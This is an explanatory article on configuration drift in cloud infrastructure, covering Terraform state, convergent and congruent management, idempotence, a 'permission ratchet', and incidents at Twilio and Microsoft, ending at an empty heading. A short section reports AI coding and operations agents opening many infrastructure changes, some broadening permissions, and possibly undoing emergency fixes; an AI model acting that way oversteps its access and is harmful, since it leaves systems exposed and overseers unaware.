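# Configuration drift from accumulated small automated changes to infrastructure

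## What infrastructure configuration is and what it means for it to drift

Infrastructure configuration consists of the settings that determine how an organisation's servers, networks, storage and permissions behave, such as which connections a machine accepts, who may read a set of files, and how many copies of a program run at once. Configuration drift occurs when those settings gradually depart from the description that engineers wrote for them. The term comes from system administration and is now common in cloud computing, where organisations rent machines and services from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud and adjust them through software. A related problem, which has no settled name, occurs when a system matches its description exactly but a long series of small edits, each approved separately, has made the description itself unsafe.

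A wrong configuration setting can leave data exposed even when every program works correctly. According to guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quoted in Route Fifty's *NIST offers tips on security configuration management* (2011), a system's configuration "has a direct impact on the security posture of the system".

### A small system and what changes it

An online shop might have four pieces of infrastructure. A web server delivers the shop's pages to the public. It also has a diagnostic page, with no password, where staff can inspect any file the server can read. A firewall rule allows only addresses in the shop's office to reach the diagnostic page, which answers on port 8080 (a port is a numbered entry point for network traffic). A storage bucket, a named container for files in the cloud, holds customers' invoices. An access role, a bundle of permissions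 that a person or program can take on, lets the web server put new invoices into the bucket but not read the old ones.

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways an engineer can change any of this: clicking through the provider's web console, typing commands in a terminal, writing a program with the provider's software library, or editing infrastructure code. All four result in requests to the same programming interface at the provider.

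Many of the requests come from programs, such as a nightly script that deletes old files, a deployment pipeline that deploys newly approved code, or an autoscaler that starts a second web server at busy hours and stops it afterwards. The provider may also make changes itself. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* mentions automatic database upgrades among the settings that customers can hand over to AWS.

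Operations agents, which are language models with tools for inspecting and changing running infrastructure, are the newest source of changes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, note that Azure, AWS and Google Cloud all offer agent services for operating and troubleshooting cloud systems, and that these agents act on the same resources as human operators. They also note that whoever sends a request knows the reason for it but sees only part of the system, while the provider holds the state of the whole system but isn't given the reason. In the shop example, the engineer who built the diagnostic page remembers why it has no password, but a later request to change the rule for port 8080 doesn't include that reason.

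### Infrastructure as code

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and permissions in versioned text files that a tool puts into effect. The approach goes back at least to CFEngine, which Mark Burgess created in 1993. The dominant tool today is HashiCorp's Terraform, which had 62% of the market in 2025 according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

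A Terraform file for the shop has four blocks. The server's block gives its size and the operating-system image it starts from, and refers to the firewall rule by name. The firewall rule's block gives the port number, the protocol and the office's addresses. The bucket's block may contain little more than a name, and the role's block grants permission to write to that bucket. The file doesn't list the steps for building any of this. An engineer runs a "plan" command, which prints what must be created, changed or deleted to make the system match the files, and then an "apply" command, which makes those changes.

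Because the description is text, a team can manage it like program code. The team keeps every old version and proposes each change as a pull request, an edit that a colleague can read and then accept or reject. Some organisations also automate the apply step. The principles of OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, call for software that fetches the approved description automatically. This software is usually a controller, a program that repeatedly compares the running system with its intended state and acts to correct any differences.

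### Declared, recorded and live state

Declared state is the configuration that the files describe. Live state is the configuration that the running system has. Recorded state is the list Terraform keeps, in its own file, of what it created and the settings it last read.

HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains why Terraform keeps this record. Terraform has to match each name in the files to one particular machine at the provider, and the record stores that match. Early prototypes had no record and instead put identifying tags on the cloud resources, but the developers found that some resources do not accept tags. The record also stores the dependencies between resources, so that Terraform can still delete them in a workable order after an engineer has removed their blocks from the files.

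A third use of Terraform's saved copy of the live system is to make planning faster. By default, Terraform reads the live settings before every plan. Each query takes hundreds of milliseconds, and providers limit how many a customer may send, so users with large systems often turn this refresh off. Terraform then compares the files with an old copy of the live system.

The firewall rule for port 8080 can end up in any of these positions:

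| Situation | Declared | Recorded | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a deployment | Office only | Office only | Office only |
| A reviewer approves closing the port, but nobody has applied the edit | Closed | Office only | Office only |
| An engineer opens the port in the web console | Office only | Office only | Anyone |
| A colleague then updates the record from the live system | Office only | Anyone | Anyone |
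| The engineer opens the port while the edit to close it is waiting | Closed | Office only | Anyone |

Opening the port in the console is an out-of-band change, one made directly to the live system without going through the code. Updating the record afterwards makes it match the live system, but the code still restricts the port to the office, so the next ordinary apply will restore that restriction whether or not anyone wants it. Reconciliation means making the declared and live states agree again, by changing either one.

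The files, the record and the live state can also differ for the shop's other resources. If someone deletes the web server by hand, the files still describe it, and so does the record until the next refresh. If an engineer adds a permission to the access role in the console, which AWS lists among typical quick fixes, the live role grants more than its block specifies. A second bucket, made by hand for a weekend's data export, appears in neither the files nor the record. Yang and colleagues, in their work on reconciliation, stress that Terraform cannot detect such resources at all. Live state can also be wrong from the start. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes bugs and inconsistencies in providers' interfaces that leave a new resource with missing attributes and raise no error.

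CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, traditionally previewed a deployment by comparing the new files with the previous files, without checking the live system. In November 2025, AWS introduced a preview that compares the new files, the previous deployment and the live settings (AWS, 2025). The "previous deployment" is similar to Terraform's record, but it holds the settings specified in the last files rather than those the tool last found.

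### What "drift" has meant

The meaning of "configuration drift" has changed. Morris (2012), in *Configuration Drift*, used the term for servers that become increasingly different from one another through manual changes and "general entropy". He believed he had either coined it or picked it up, most likely from people at Puppet Labs. *Phoenix Server* (2012) defined drift as ad hoc changes that go unrecorded. By 2021, when Infrastructure as Code published the essay *Snowflakes as Code*, the term had come to mean a mismatch between code and the infrastructure that engineers deploy from it.

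The newer meaning excludes one older problem. Many teams keep separate copies of their files for testing and production. If someone repairs a fault in the production copy but not in the testing copy, the two environments will differ. This is drift in Morris's sense, but each environment still matches its own files.

Even within HashiCorp's documentation, definitions of drift differ. *Run a refresh-only operation* defines it as a mismatch between the live system and the record. *Health* instead compares the live system with the files, and excludes outside changes that do not contradict the files, which it calls "state drift". The second comparison is more useful for security because reviewers approve the files. Configuration drift, in this narrow sense, is a difference between declared and live state that builds up over time.

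Drift of this kind need not be dangerous. When an autoscaler changes the number of running servers, AWS's newer preview treats the difference as expected and leaves it alone. Drift can also protect a system. Suppose an engineer discovers an intrusion at night and uses the console to block port 8080 entirely. The live system no longer matches its files, but it is safer, and a routine apply the next morning would reopen the port to the office.

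### When the description itself becomes unsafe

The broader problem can arise without any out-of-band change. In March the shop's customers ask to download their past invoices, and a reviewer approves an edit that lets the web server's role read the bucket. In June a contractor needs the diagnostic page, and a different reviewer adds the contractor's addresses to the firewall rule. By September the contractor's staff are working from home, on addresses that change every few days, and an approved edit opens port 8080 to everyone. Each edit had a sensible reason, but together they let anyone on the internet open a page that has no password and read every invoice the shop has issued.

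A Terraform plan at that point would show no changes, because the files, the record and the live system match in every detail. But the system now violates an invariant, a property of the whole system that must hold after every change. The invariant is that no path leads from the internet to customers' invoices. The March edit was harmless while only the office could reach the diagnostic page, and nobody reviewing the firewall in September had reason to look at the role. Accumulated change, the broad sense of "drift", is the joint effect of many changes, including those that reviewers approved and tools recorded correctly.

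HashiCorp's training exercise *Manage resource drift* gives a small example. The learner starts with a server that accepts administrators' connections on port 22 from any address. Working outside Terraform, the learner creates a firewall group that opens port 8080 to any address and attaches it to the server, replacing the original group. Terraform reports the change. To reconcile it, the learner adds the new group to the configuration files, imports it into Terraform's record of the infrastructure, and applies the configuration with both groups attached. This removes the drift, but the server now accepts connections from any address on two ports instead of one. That hardly matters for a server that only hosts a greeting, but in a real system the same procedure would clear the drift warning and leave the second port exposed.

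Drift detection compares settings with their description, so it cannot report accumulated change. It also misses some drift in the narrow sense. According to AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection*, CloudFormation checks only properties that the files set explicitly. If the bucket's block leaves out the option that blocks public access, someone could change that option in the console and the check would not count it as drift. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* describes a similar limit for software that someone installs inside a server.

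HashiCorp also sells a separate function, continuous validation, which tests conditions that engineers write themselves. Its examples include checking that a website responds and that a certificate is not due for renewal. A team could try to write an invariant as such a condition, but someone would have to think of the invariant first, and comparing files with live settings will not identify it.

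### Agents and the rate of change

One attentive engineer can remember three edits in a year, but the number of edits is rising, and agents account for much of the growth. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 infrastructure-code pull requests that people, conventional bots and AI agents opened on GitHub between January 2025 and May 2026. Agents opened fewer than 100 a month before May 2025, but 8,057 of the roughly 35,400 opened in May 2026. Agents opened most of their requests under a developer's own account, and only traces in the commits showed that an agent was involved. Project maintainers merged 87% of the requests opened this way over the whole period.

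The median request from an agent working under a developer's account changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for a human request, so these requests are not especially small and reviewers have more to read each time. An estimated 14.2% of the agents' requests broadened somebody's permissions, compared with 9.8% of human requests, although the study's statistical checks do not establish that difference. Even if the true rates are equal, the number of requests matters. At 14.2%, agents working under developers' accounts would have made roughly a thousand requests to broaden permissions in May 2026 alone. This rough extrapolation covers only GitHub projects whose pull requests mention one of a handful of tools. The situation inside companies' private systems is harder to know.

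An agent that edits files adds to accumulated change even if every edit passes review. An operations agent with direct access to the live system can also cause configuration drift, and it can undo an emergency fix without knowing why the fix was made. If agents make such changes routinely, perhaps hundreds a week in one organisation, the systems may stay safe as long as each change is about as good as an engineer's would have been. But their safety may also have depended partly on the slower pace of human work, when a few people made most of the changes and could remember why.

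## Why live systems diverge from their specification

Live systems diverged from their specifications long before cloud computing. Around 2000, system administrators managing hundreds of Unix servers disagreed about what caused this and how to fix it. Some wanted to make the same changes in the same order on every machine, while others wanted changes that give the same result regardless of the order they run in or the machine's history.

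### Divergence, convergence and congruence

In *Why Order Matters*, Traugott and Brown (2002) sorted ways of managing servers into divergent, convergent and congruent by comparing each server's disk contents with a baseline. The baseline is the description an administrator would use to build a new server.

Under divergent management, servers drift away from the baseline. Updates fail to install on some machines, security holes stay open, and staff spend much of their time on emergencies. A team can test for divergence by comparing how it makes a change on its production servers, how it adds that change to the build for new servers, and how it applies the change to a server that was down that day. If the methods differ, the servers have probably diverged. Hand edits are an obvious cause, but Traugott and Brown also list changes by two independent automatic agents on the same computer. In the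 online shop, a nightly script and a deployment pipeline that both edited the web server's settings would be an example, even if each worked as intended.

Under convergent management, a tool repeatedly checks certain files and corrects them, so servers move towards the baseline. If a team can readily say that its tool manages a few hundred files or fewer, that suggests convergence, because most of the disk is outside the tool's control. The team has to test every change on every production server, since unknown differences remain, and changes fail more often on older machines. Traugott and Brown still thought this far better than divergence, but they knew of no diverged infrastructure that had become congruent through convergence alone. By their definition, a cloud account managed with Terraform is convergent rather than congruent if it also contains resources that someone made by hand.

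Congruent servers match a complete description of everything on their disks except users' data and logs. A team can test for congruence by asking how it would rebuild its oldest and most complicated server after losing it. Management is probably congruent if a program can repeat years of administrators' work in an hour, unattended, and only users' data has to come from backup. Under congruent management, any departure from the description indicates a fault in code, procedure or security. Traugott and Brown advise treating it like a break-in, by correcting the cause and then rebuilding the server.

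These categories come from the two men's experience, not from a survey. They believed that nearly all organisations were divergent, and the only purpose-built congruent tool they knew of in production use was ISconf, which Traugott had helped to create. In 1994 he needed to control 300 machines quickly, so he built the first version around an existing program that happened to process its list in the same order every time. He saw the value of this fixed order only later, when he tried tools without it.

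### Why the order of changes matters

An administration tool usually runs on the machine it changes and relies on that machine's operating system, shared libraries and configuration files. A change may replace any of these, so one change can affect how the tool carries out the next.

Traugott and Brown's example is an upgrade of CFEngine, Burgess's configuration tool, from version 1 to version 2. The new version accepted instructions that the old one did not understand. If a server receives the new program before the new configuration file, the upgrade works. If the file arrives first, the old program fails when it tries to run the file, and the server may no longer have a way to install the new program. The two changes do not commute, meaning that their order affects the result.

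The order of changes can matter even when the tool itself stays intact. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) gives an example for Puppet, a widely used tool that brings servers into line with a written description. Suppose two identical servers run Ubuntu 14.04, a version of Linux, and have the programming language Perl but not the language Go. A reviewer approves two changes, one to remove Perl and one to install Go. On this version of Ubuntu, Go needs Perl.

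| Step | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Perl only | Perl only |
| First change | Remove Perl: neither language remains | Install Go: both are present |
| Second change | Install Go, which brings Perl back: both are present | Remove Perl, which takes Go with it: neither remains |

Puppet can apply the same two changes to two servers without reporting an error on either. It may apply them in any order unless the code declares a dependency, and programmers often omit dependencies by mistake. *Detecting Missing Dependencies and Notifiers in Puppet Programs* (2019) explains that code with missing dependencies can work in some circumstances and break in others.

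Traugott and Brown propose recording changes in the order in which a team first tested them and replaying that order on every machine. The team adds corrections to the end of the list and never edits earlier entries. They calculate that eight changes have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so checking them all would take 4.6 years at an hour for each build and test. Reusing the order the team has already tested adds no testing time.

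That calculation overstates the difficulty, because most teams would set aside the changes that cannot affect each other and work out an order only for the rest. Traugott and Brown reply that nobody can be sure which changes are independent, since two software packages may interfere with each other without any declared connection. They call their theoretical argument a thought experiment and do not claim to have proved it. They also leave open the possibility that order would not matter if administrators used a sufficiently restricted language.

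Shambaugh and colleagues later made some progress on this approach. They translated Puppet code into a small, loop-free language of file operations, and their tool can determine whether every order the code permits gives the same result. The guarantee depends on how accurately the translation represents what each package does. Still, the tool weakens the claim that fixing one order is the only practical way to get predictable servers.

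A fixed order can also cause problems when several people write the code. Shambaugh and colleagues describe two modules that both install the utilities make and m4, which do not depend on each other. As a precaution, one author puts make first and the other puts m4 first. Puppet then rejects the combined modules because the two orders form a cycle. One team with one list can avoid this, but it gets harder when many teams or programs contribute changes.

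### Changes that aim at a goal

With Mark Burgess's CFEngine, the administrator describes what the system should look like, and CFEngine makes corrections until the system matches, then makes no further changes. *Computer Immunology* (Burgess, 1998) compared the ideal computer to a body that repairs minor damage without a doctor. *Testable System Administration* (Burgess, 2011) uses the example of satellite navigation. A driver enters a destination, not a list of turns, so the device can work out a new route after a road closure.

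The principle has a simple mathematical form. Let *q* be the present value of a setting, *q₀* the value that the administrator wants, and *C* the operation that a tool applies. Burgess and Couch (2021), in *On system rollback and totalised fields*, describe a convergent operation with two equations:

*C*(*q*) = *q₀* for every starting value *q*

*C*(*q₀*) = *q₀*

By the first equation, the operation reaches the goal from any starting point. By the second, it leaves the setting unchanged once it is right. Running the operation twice therefore has the same effect as running it once, *C*(*C*(*q*)) = *C*(*q*), a property called idempotence. "Set the number of web servers to four" is idempotent, while "add two web servers" is not. If the reply to the "add" command is lost in a network fault and a program sends the command again, the shop ends up with two servers too many.

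For a system with many settings, Burgess also requires the parts to be independent, meaning that each operation must change only its own setting. Suppose *C₁* restricts port 8080 to the office and *C₂* makes the invoice bucket private. Then *C₁C₂* = *C₂C₁*, so a tool can apply them in either order. Removing Perl and installing Go fail this condition, because each command can change whether both languages are present.

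Two operations with different goals for the same setting do not commute either. If *Cₐ* opens a port and *C_b* closes it, the port ends up in whichever state the last operation set. Each operation is convergent by itself, but two controllers that kept applying them would undo each other's changes indefinitely. This is one way Traugott and Brown's two automatic agents can cause divergence.

### How well each approach holds up

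Burgess and Couch object to replaying changes mainly because some events go unrecorded. Replaying the same list of changes produces identical machines only if the machines start out identical and nothing else alters them. But users, crashes and intruders alter real machines all the time. In one of their examples, an administrator removes a firewall, a virus infects the computer, and the administrator puts the firewall back. The two recorded changes cancel out, but the computer is still infected.

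Traugott and Brown accept that a convergent tool handles unrecorded changes better than a congruent one, because it works from the server's current state. Their congruent servers need separate monitoring to detect a deviation, and usually a rebuild to remove it.

However, CFEngine would also miss the virus unless its description covered something the virus had changed. If a server has 10,000 settings and the description lists 300, the tool can run every hour for years without correcting any of the other 9,700. Burgess (2000), in *On the theory of system administration*, recognised that an incomplete policy determines only part of a system's state. An unmanaged setting may look harmless for years before it interferes with a later change. Couch, Hart and colleagues (2003), in *Seeking Closure in an Open World*, call such a hidden fact a latent variable. They mention Linux servers in which the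 make of the network card was unimportant until someone installed a second identical card. A known bug then sent traffic out through the wrong card.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Burgess conceded in 2011 that his approach applies "only partially" to real systems, largely because software packages tie many settings together. He added that it had still worked well on millions of computers.

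Idempotence has also been difficult to achieve in practice. In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code* (2013), Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues ran about 300 public scripts for Chef, a tool similar to Puppet, and found 92 that were not idempotent in their test environment. Chef's built-in operations are idempotent, but script authors often add shell commands that are not. Among 665 public collections of Chef scripts, 364 contained at least one block of such commands.

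Even idempotent steps can form a sequence that is not idempotent. Shambaugh and colleagues give the example of copying a file and then deleting the original, which fails on the second run because there is nothing left to copy. In their Perl and Go example, suppose Puppet is set to always remove Perl first, and a server starts with both languages. The first run removes both, and Puppet does not reinstall Go because it checked for Go before the removal. The second run installs Go and brings Perl back. If Puppet reapplies the description regularly, the server will alternate between the two states, because no state can satisfy the description.

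Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code*, examined 447 open-source repositories and 94 private projects at two companies, and found that idempotency defects were infrequent but persistent. Their results are not directly comparable with those for the 92 scripts, because Hummer and colleagues deliberately ran code under conditions that might expose the fault. Constant repetition can make a fault more damaging. Gu (2026), in *Reliable Cloud System Management*, notes that programs that continuously reconcile systems largely eliminate accidental human mistakes, but their own bugs can continuously damage systems that were working properly.

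Ordered replay keeps known changes from leaving machines in different states, while convergence undoes unrecorded changes to the settings it covers. Neither method helps when the description is unsafe, as the shop's was by September.

Couch and colleagues proposed restricting what people may change as a compromise. Their university, Tufts, certified a few standard configurations for desktop computers. Users could depart from them, but support staff would then offer only to restore the standard configuration and would not investigate faults they could not repair. The university gave up some flexibility to make its computers more predictable.

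### Replacing servers instead of editing them

Immutable infrastructure takes this restriction further by banning all edits to running servers. To make a change, a team builds a new disk image, tests it, starts new servers from it, moves traffic to them and deletes the old ones. The phoenix servers of the early 2010s followed the same idea.

In Burgess's notation, replacement is a convergent operation on the whole disk. The new server contains the image, including all the settings that nobody thought to list, regardless of what the old server contained. Replacement also avoids the problem of a tool altering itself, because the program that writes the image normally runs from somewhere else. Order still matters while the team builds the image, but the team builds it once and every server receives the same result, which makes replacement a practical way to achieve congruence.

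Immutable infrastructure creates servers by copying an image and forbids later edits to the copies. Traugott and Brown had already described part of this approach. When new servers needed about forty minutes to replay their accumulated changes, the administrators saved a finished disk as the next starting point. But Traugott and Brown also warned about "cloning", in which administrators copy an image and then edit each copy for years.

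Burgess was sceptical of wiping and rebuilding servers, which he compared to demolishing a building to change a lightbulb. His objection is weaker in the cloud, where an autoscaler may create and delete servers many times a day. But he was right that people rebuild partly because they cannot easily find out what changed. If an attacker entered through a weakness in the image, all servers rebuilt from that image will have the same weakness.

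Images also go out of date, so each security fix requires a new image. Traugott and Brown repeatedly found that a list of packages that had built a working machine no longer did so a few weeks later, because public servers were supplying newer versions. Pinning the version numbers solves that problem, but someone then has to update them.

Much of a system remains mutable even when its servers are immutable. The shop could replace its web server every night, but it could not replace the invoice bucket with an empty one. Data can also limit which servers will work, since an older program may be unable to read what a newer one has written. The cloud provider stores the access role and the firewall rule outside any disk image, so an engineer can change them in the console while every server still matches its image. The edits that exposed the shop's invoices between March and September were all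 to the role and the firewall, so replacing the server every night would not have reversed any of them.

Replacing only some parts can also create new problems. Burgess and Couch point out that a partial restoration may leave a system in a state it has never been in and that nobody intended. If the shop restored an old server image but kept its current firewall rule, an old diagnostic page could become reachable from the internet for the first time.

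### Why engineers still bypass the code

Modern tools let engineers send every change through reviewed files, but they often have good reasons not to. In their work on reconciliation, Yang and colleagues describe three typical situations, based on interviews with a major cloud provider.

During an incident, engineers want an immediate fix, so they use tools that call the provider's interface directly. When they tune performance, they may try many values for a setting such as a scaling factor, and writing and deploying code for each trial takes much longer than clicking a button or typing one command. When they debug a live system, they switch on extra logging or tracing and set up temporary dashboards, which infrastructure code does little to support.

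The interviews show why people bypass the code but do not measure how often. They suggest that a rule against direct changes could prolong an outage or discourage useful experiments. Some out-of-band changes are automated. Among the incident tools Yang and colleagues mention, AWS Systems Manager Automation and Azure Sentinel Playbooks run prepared procedures automatically.

When maintainers of infrastructure code find a change in the live system that the code doesn't include, they have to decide whether to keep it. An extra logging service, for example, may be left over from an afternoon's debugging, or another team may now rely on it. Yang and colleagues built NSync, a system that uses language models to infer the purpose of such changes from the provider's logs and write the changes back into the code.

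## How separately approved changes add up to open access

Temporary access that engineers leave in place can combine with access someone else granted for another reason, even on a machine nobody considers sensitive.

### Three sensible approvals

Suppose the shop also has a test server, in a network separate from the production network that serves customers. Developers try out new programs on this server, and one of these programs runs any command it receives on port 8443. The invoice bucket accepts requests only from the production network, and only from roles with permission to read it.

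In February a delivery company needs to send trial messages to the test server from addresses that change daily, so a developer proposes opening port 8443 to the whole internet. The reviewer confirms that the server holds no customer data and cannot reach production, and approves the change. In May an engineer wants to test a fix for wrongly calculated tax on real invoices. Someone on the data team approves a role that lets the test server read the bucket but not alter it. A network administrator approves a link between the two networks because both belong to the shop and the request describes the link as temporary. The engineer finishes in two days and starts other work, but nobody removes the link.

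The invariant is still that no path leads from the internet to customers' invoices. It fails only when all three changes are in place:

| Port open to the internet | Role can read invoices | Link to production | Can an outsider read the invoices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No, the bucket rejects requests from the test network |
| Yes | No | Yes | No, the server has no permission to read them |
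| No | Yes | Yes | No, outsiders cannot reach the server |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two of the changes are safe together, so comparing each request with the earlier ones, one at a time, would not have revealed the problem. No reviewer got the facts wrong. The February approval depended on the server having no access to data and no route to production, and both conditions stopped being true in May. Nobody looked at that approval again, because nobody was changing the firewall rule.

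Approving changes one by one can preserve an invariant through any number of changes, provided the system satisfies it at the start and every reviewer confirms that the whole system will still satisfy it after each change. But reviewers usually check only whether a change is reasonable given what they know about the part it affects. Checking the whole system by eye is rarely feasible, so engineers have built tools that test invariants automatically.

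A Russian hacking group reached Microsoft's corporate email by a similar route, in an attack that Microsoft detected in January 2024. According to iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft*, the group first guessed a password in an old test environment that did not require a second login step. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the attackers then found an old test application with elevated access to the corporate environment. They used it to create more applications and to obtain a role that gave them access to mailboxes. The case has the same parts as the example, but they may not have come about in the same way.

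### How the odds grow

Large numbers of changes would make trouble likely even if only faulty changes could do harm. Suppose each change has the same probability *p* of containing a dangerous fault that reviewers miss, and suppose the faults are independent. One change is free of such faults with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* changes are all free of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one fault is therefore:

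1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one in a thousand approved changes is dangerous, *p* is 0.001. The chance of at least one dangerous change is then about 18% after 200 changes and 63% after 1,000. An organisation that makes 200 changes a week would reach 1,000 in five weeks. To keep the chance below 5% over that period, it could let through only about one dangerous change in every 20,000 it approves.

This formula doesn't cover the test server, where no single change was faulty. For that kind of failure, the relevant number is the number of possible combinations of changes. A set of *n* changes contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 changes form 19,900 pairs. They also form 1,313,400 groups of three, such as the port, the role and the link.

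Most of these combinations are harmless because the changes are unrelated, such as a firewall rule for one server and a backup schedule for another. The counts are therefore upper limits on the number of dangerous combinations, but they grow much faster than the number of changes. If one pair in 100,000 is dangerous and the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous pair among 200 changes is about 18%, the same as the chance of at least one faulty change in the earlier calculation. For 400 changes, the chance of at least one faulty change rises to 33%, while the chance of at least one dangerous pair rises to 55%.

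Attackers can start from a machine they have already entered and try whatever it can reach, without examining every combination. Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, warns in *State of Cloud Security* (2026) that autonomous agents can now combine ordinary weaknesses, such as over-broad permissions and old access keys, into intrusions lasting several days.

### Why faults are not independent

Real changes share authors, reviewers and templates, so their faults tend to come in groups. Suppose the 1,000 changes consist of 100 templates, each copied ten times, and a template is faulty with probability 0.001. The chance of at least one fault falls from 63% to about 10%, but any fault now appears in ten places, so the average number of faults stays the same.

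*The Evolution of Network Configuration* (Kim, Benson and colleagues, 2011) tracks five years of changes to routers, switches and firewalls at Georgia Tech and the University of Wisconsin. Many of the changes were related. Administrators at Georgia Tech, for example, added one traffic policy to about 40 firewalls. Changes peaked in August at both universities because administrators saved large changes for the summer, when fewer people were using the networks. If reviewers are also busier then, they may miss more faults in the changes that affect the most devices.

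Changes can also be related through shared definitions. Firewall administrators often name a group of addresses and use the name in many rules. Kim and colleagues found that when administrators edited such a group, they also edited rules that referred to it. But adding an address to a group affects every rule that uses the name, including any the administrator has forgotten. A reviewer who sees one new address in a list may not know how many permissions it will grant.

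### The permission ratchet

Access also tends to grow because people complain when a missing permission stops their work, but don't notice permissions they don't need and so have little reason to give them up. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) observes that users generally contact administrators only when a system denies a request, and rarely report excessive permissions.

The person who fixes a denied request is often in a hurry and can choose among several fixes. Shen and colleagues describe a volunteer called Alice who needs to read one year's applications on a web server that admits only staff. Any of three changes would resolve her complaint. The narrowest is to write a new block of configuration for that year's folder. It is quicker to give her access to every year's applications, or to add her to the staff group, which may also give her other permissions.

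*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) traces many over-broad grants to trial and error and to error messages that do not explain why a system refused a request. According to Shen and colleagues, 38.1% of the cases in that study ended with a new security misconfiguration.

Shen and colleagues built a tool, also called Multiview, that lists different ways to allow a request and keeps the added permissions in each to a minimum. They gave five real problems to 11 professionals and 9 graduate students. Without the tool, 44% of the fixes were insecure, compared with 2% with it. The study was small and run by the tool's inventors, but the difference suggests that much over-granting comes from a lack of good information, which better tools could supply. Even a narrow permission adds access, though, and the role on the shop's test server completed the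 path even though it could read only one bucket.

Nobody requests the removal of access, and whoever removes a permission must first find out whether anything still depends on it. A correct removal has no visible effect, but a mistaken one causes an outage that the person is blamed for.

The Stack's *Microsoft roasted by CSRD over security key theft* reports an extreme case. A US government review board found that Microsoft had been replacing some of its cryptographic keys by hand, and stopped altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Attackers later stole a key that Microsoft had not replaced since 2016. Retiring a key differs slightly from withdrawing a permission, but the incentive to put it off is similar, because stopping prevented further outages immediately while the danger from old keys went unnoticed.

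### A temporary change at Twilio

Twilio, which sells communications software to other businesses, left one such permission in place for at least four years. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2020) describes a storage bucket that was meant to be publicly readable and from which customers' websites loaded program files. In 2015 Twilio added a folder for one product, TaskRouter, which the public could not write to at first. Five months later, engineers troubleshooting a build system changed the folder's permissions, and nobody properly reset them after solving the problem. From then on, anyone on the internet could replace the files.

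On 19 July 2020, someone using the Tor anonymity network uploaded an altered version of Twilio's TaskRouter file, which made visitors' browsers load an address that Twilio linked to a known malicious advertising campaign. Twilio received an alert about eight hours after the upload and restored the file roughly an hour later, though copies may have remained in caches for up to another day. It found no evidence that the attacker had reached customer data, and concluded that the attacker had simply been looking for open buckets.

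The breach required only one permission, so it is a better example of the ratchet than of combined changes. It also shows how faults can be copied. When Twilio audited its other buckets, it found more with improper write settings, including a backup of the original bucket with the same access policy.

Twilio then planned to improve its monitoring of changes to bucket policies. Such monitoring might have caught the original edit, but monitoring that began in 2019 would not have flagged a permission that had been there for years, so Twilio also needed the audit of existing permissions.

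### What firewall records show

The best early measurements come from *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004) by Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University, who also co-founded a company that sells firewall-analysis software. Wool examined 37 sets of firewall rules that organisations had supplied in 2000 and 2001, looking for 12 types of error. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls had rules that let any kind of traffic in from outside, and a similar share allowed insecure access to the firewall itself.

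One of the most common errors was a rule that allowed connections to any destination. Companies usually write such a rule for their staff, which is reasonable if the firewall connects only the office and the internet. But more than 86% of these firewalls had additional connections, typically to a separate network for public servers. "Any destination" then includes that network, and the rule often lets the public servers connect back into the office. If a company wrote the rule first, adding the servers later could have made it dangerous, even if both decisions looked sensible. Wool considered this the most subjective of the errors, because other rules can block the unwanted traffic.

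Upgrading a firewall's software can also leave old rules in place. A new version of the firewall had safer default settings that could have prevented five of the 12 errors. Firewalls on the newer versions averaged 7.2 errors, and those on older versions averaged 9.6. Wool thinks the likely reason for the modest difference is that the safer defaults helped only people who set up a firewall from scratch, while upgraded firewalls kept their old rules.

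Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, two manufacturers and 36 types of error. More complex firewalls again had more errors. He measured complexity mainly by counting rules, defined addresses and network connections, or lines of configuration for the second manufacturer. With complexity *FC*, the number of error types was roughly:

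8 log₁₀(*FC*) − 10

A firewall with a complexity of 1,000 would therefore have about 14 of the 36 types of error, and one with a complexity of 10,000 about 22. Wool concluded that administrators cannot manage complex rule sets effectively. That may be true, but a longer list of rules also has more chances to contain each type of error, even if every rule is equally well written. The formula for many independent changes predicts this correlation.

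Both samples came from organisations willing to pay for an audit or auditing software, and Wool acknowledged that their firewalls may have been unusually bad. He also examined each firewall at only one point in time, so his figures do not show how it reached its condition at that time.

Kim and colleagues tracked firewall configurations at two universities over five years. Georgia Tech's administrators added 249,595 lines and deleted 118,571, while Wisconsin's added 193,499 and deleted 73,827. Both universities added more than two lines for every line they deleted, and the number of access-control lines in Georgia Tech's firewalls grew sixfold.

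This growth is consistent with a ratchet but does not prove one. An access-control line can forbid traffic as well as allow it, and some of the growth came from new equipment, since Wisconsin installed about 260 firewalls during the period. The two universities may also differ from other organisations. The record includes a reversal around January 2008, when Georgia Tech's administrators deleted hundreds of lines from several core routers after removing parts of the network that the lines referred to. They knew that nothing could depend on those lines, but administrators can seldom be as sure about a permission that merely looks old.

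### Unused permissions in the cloud

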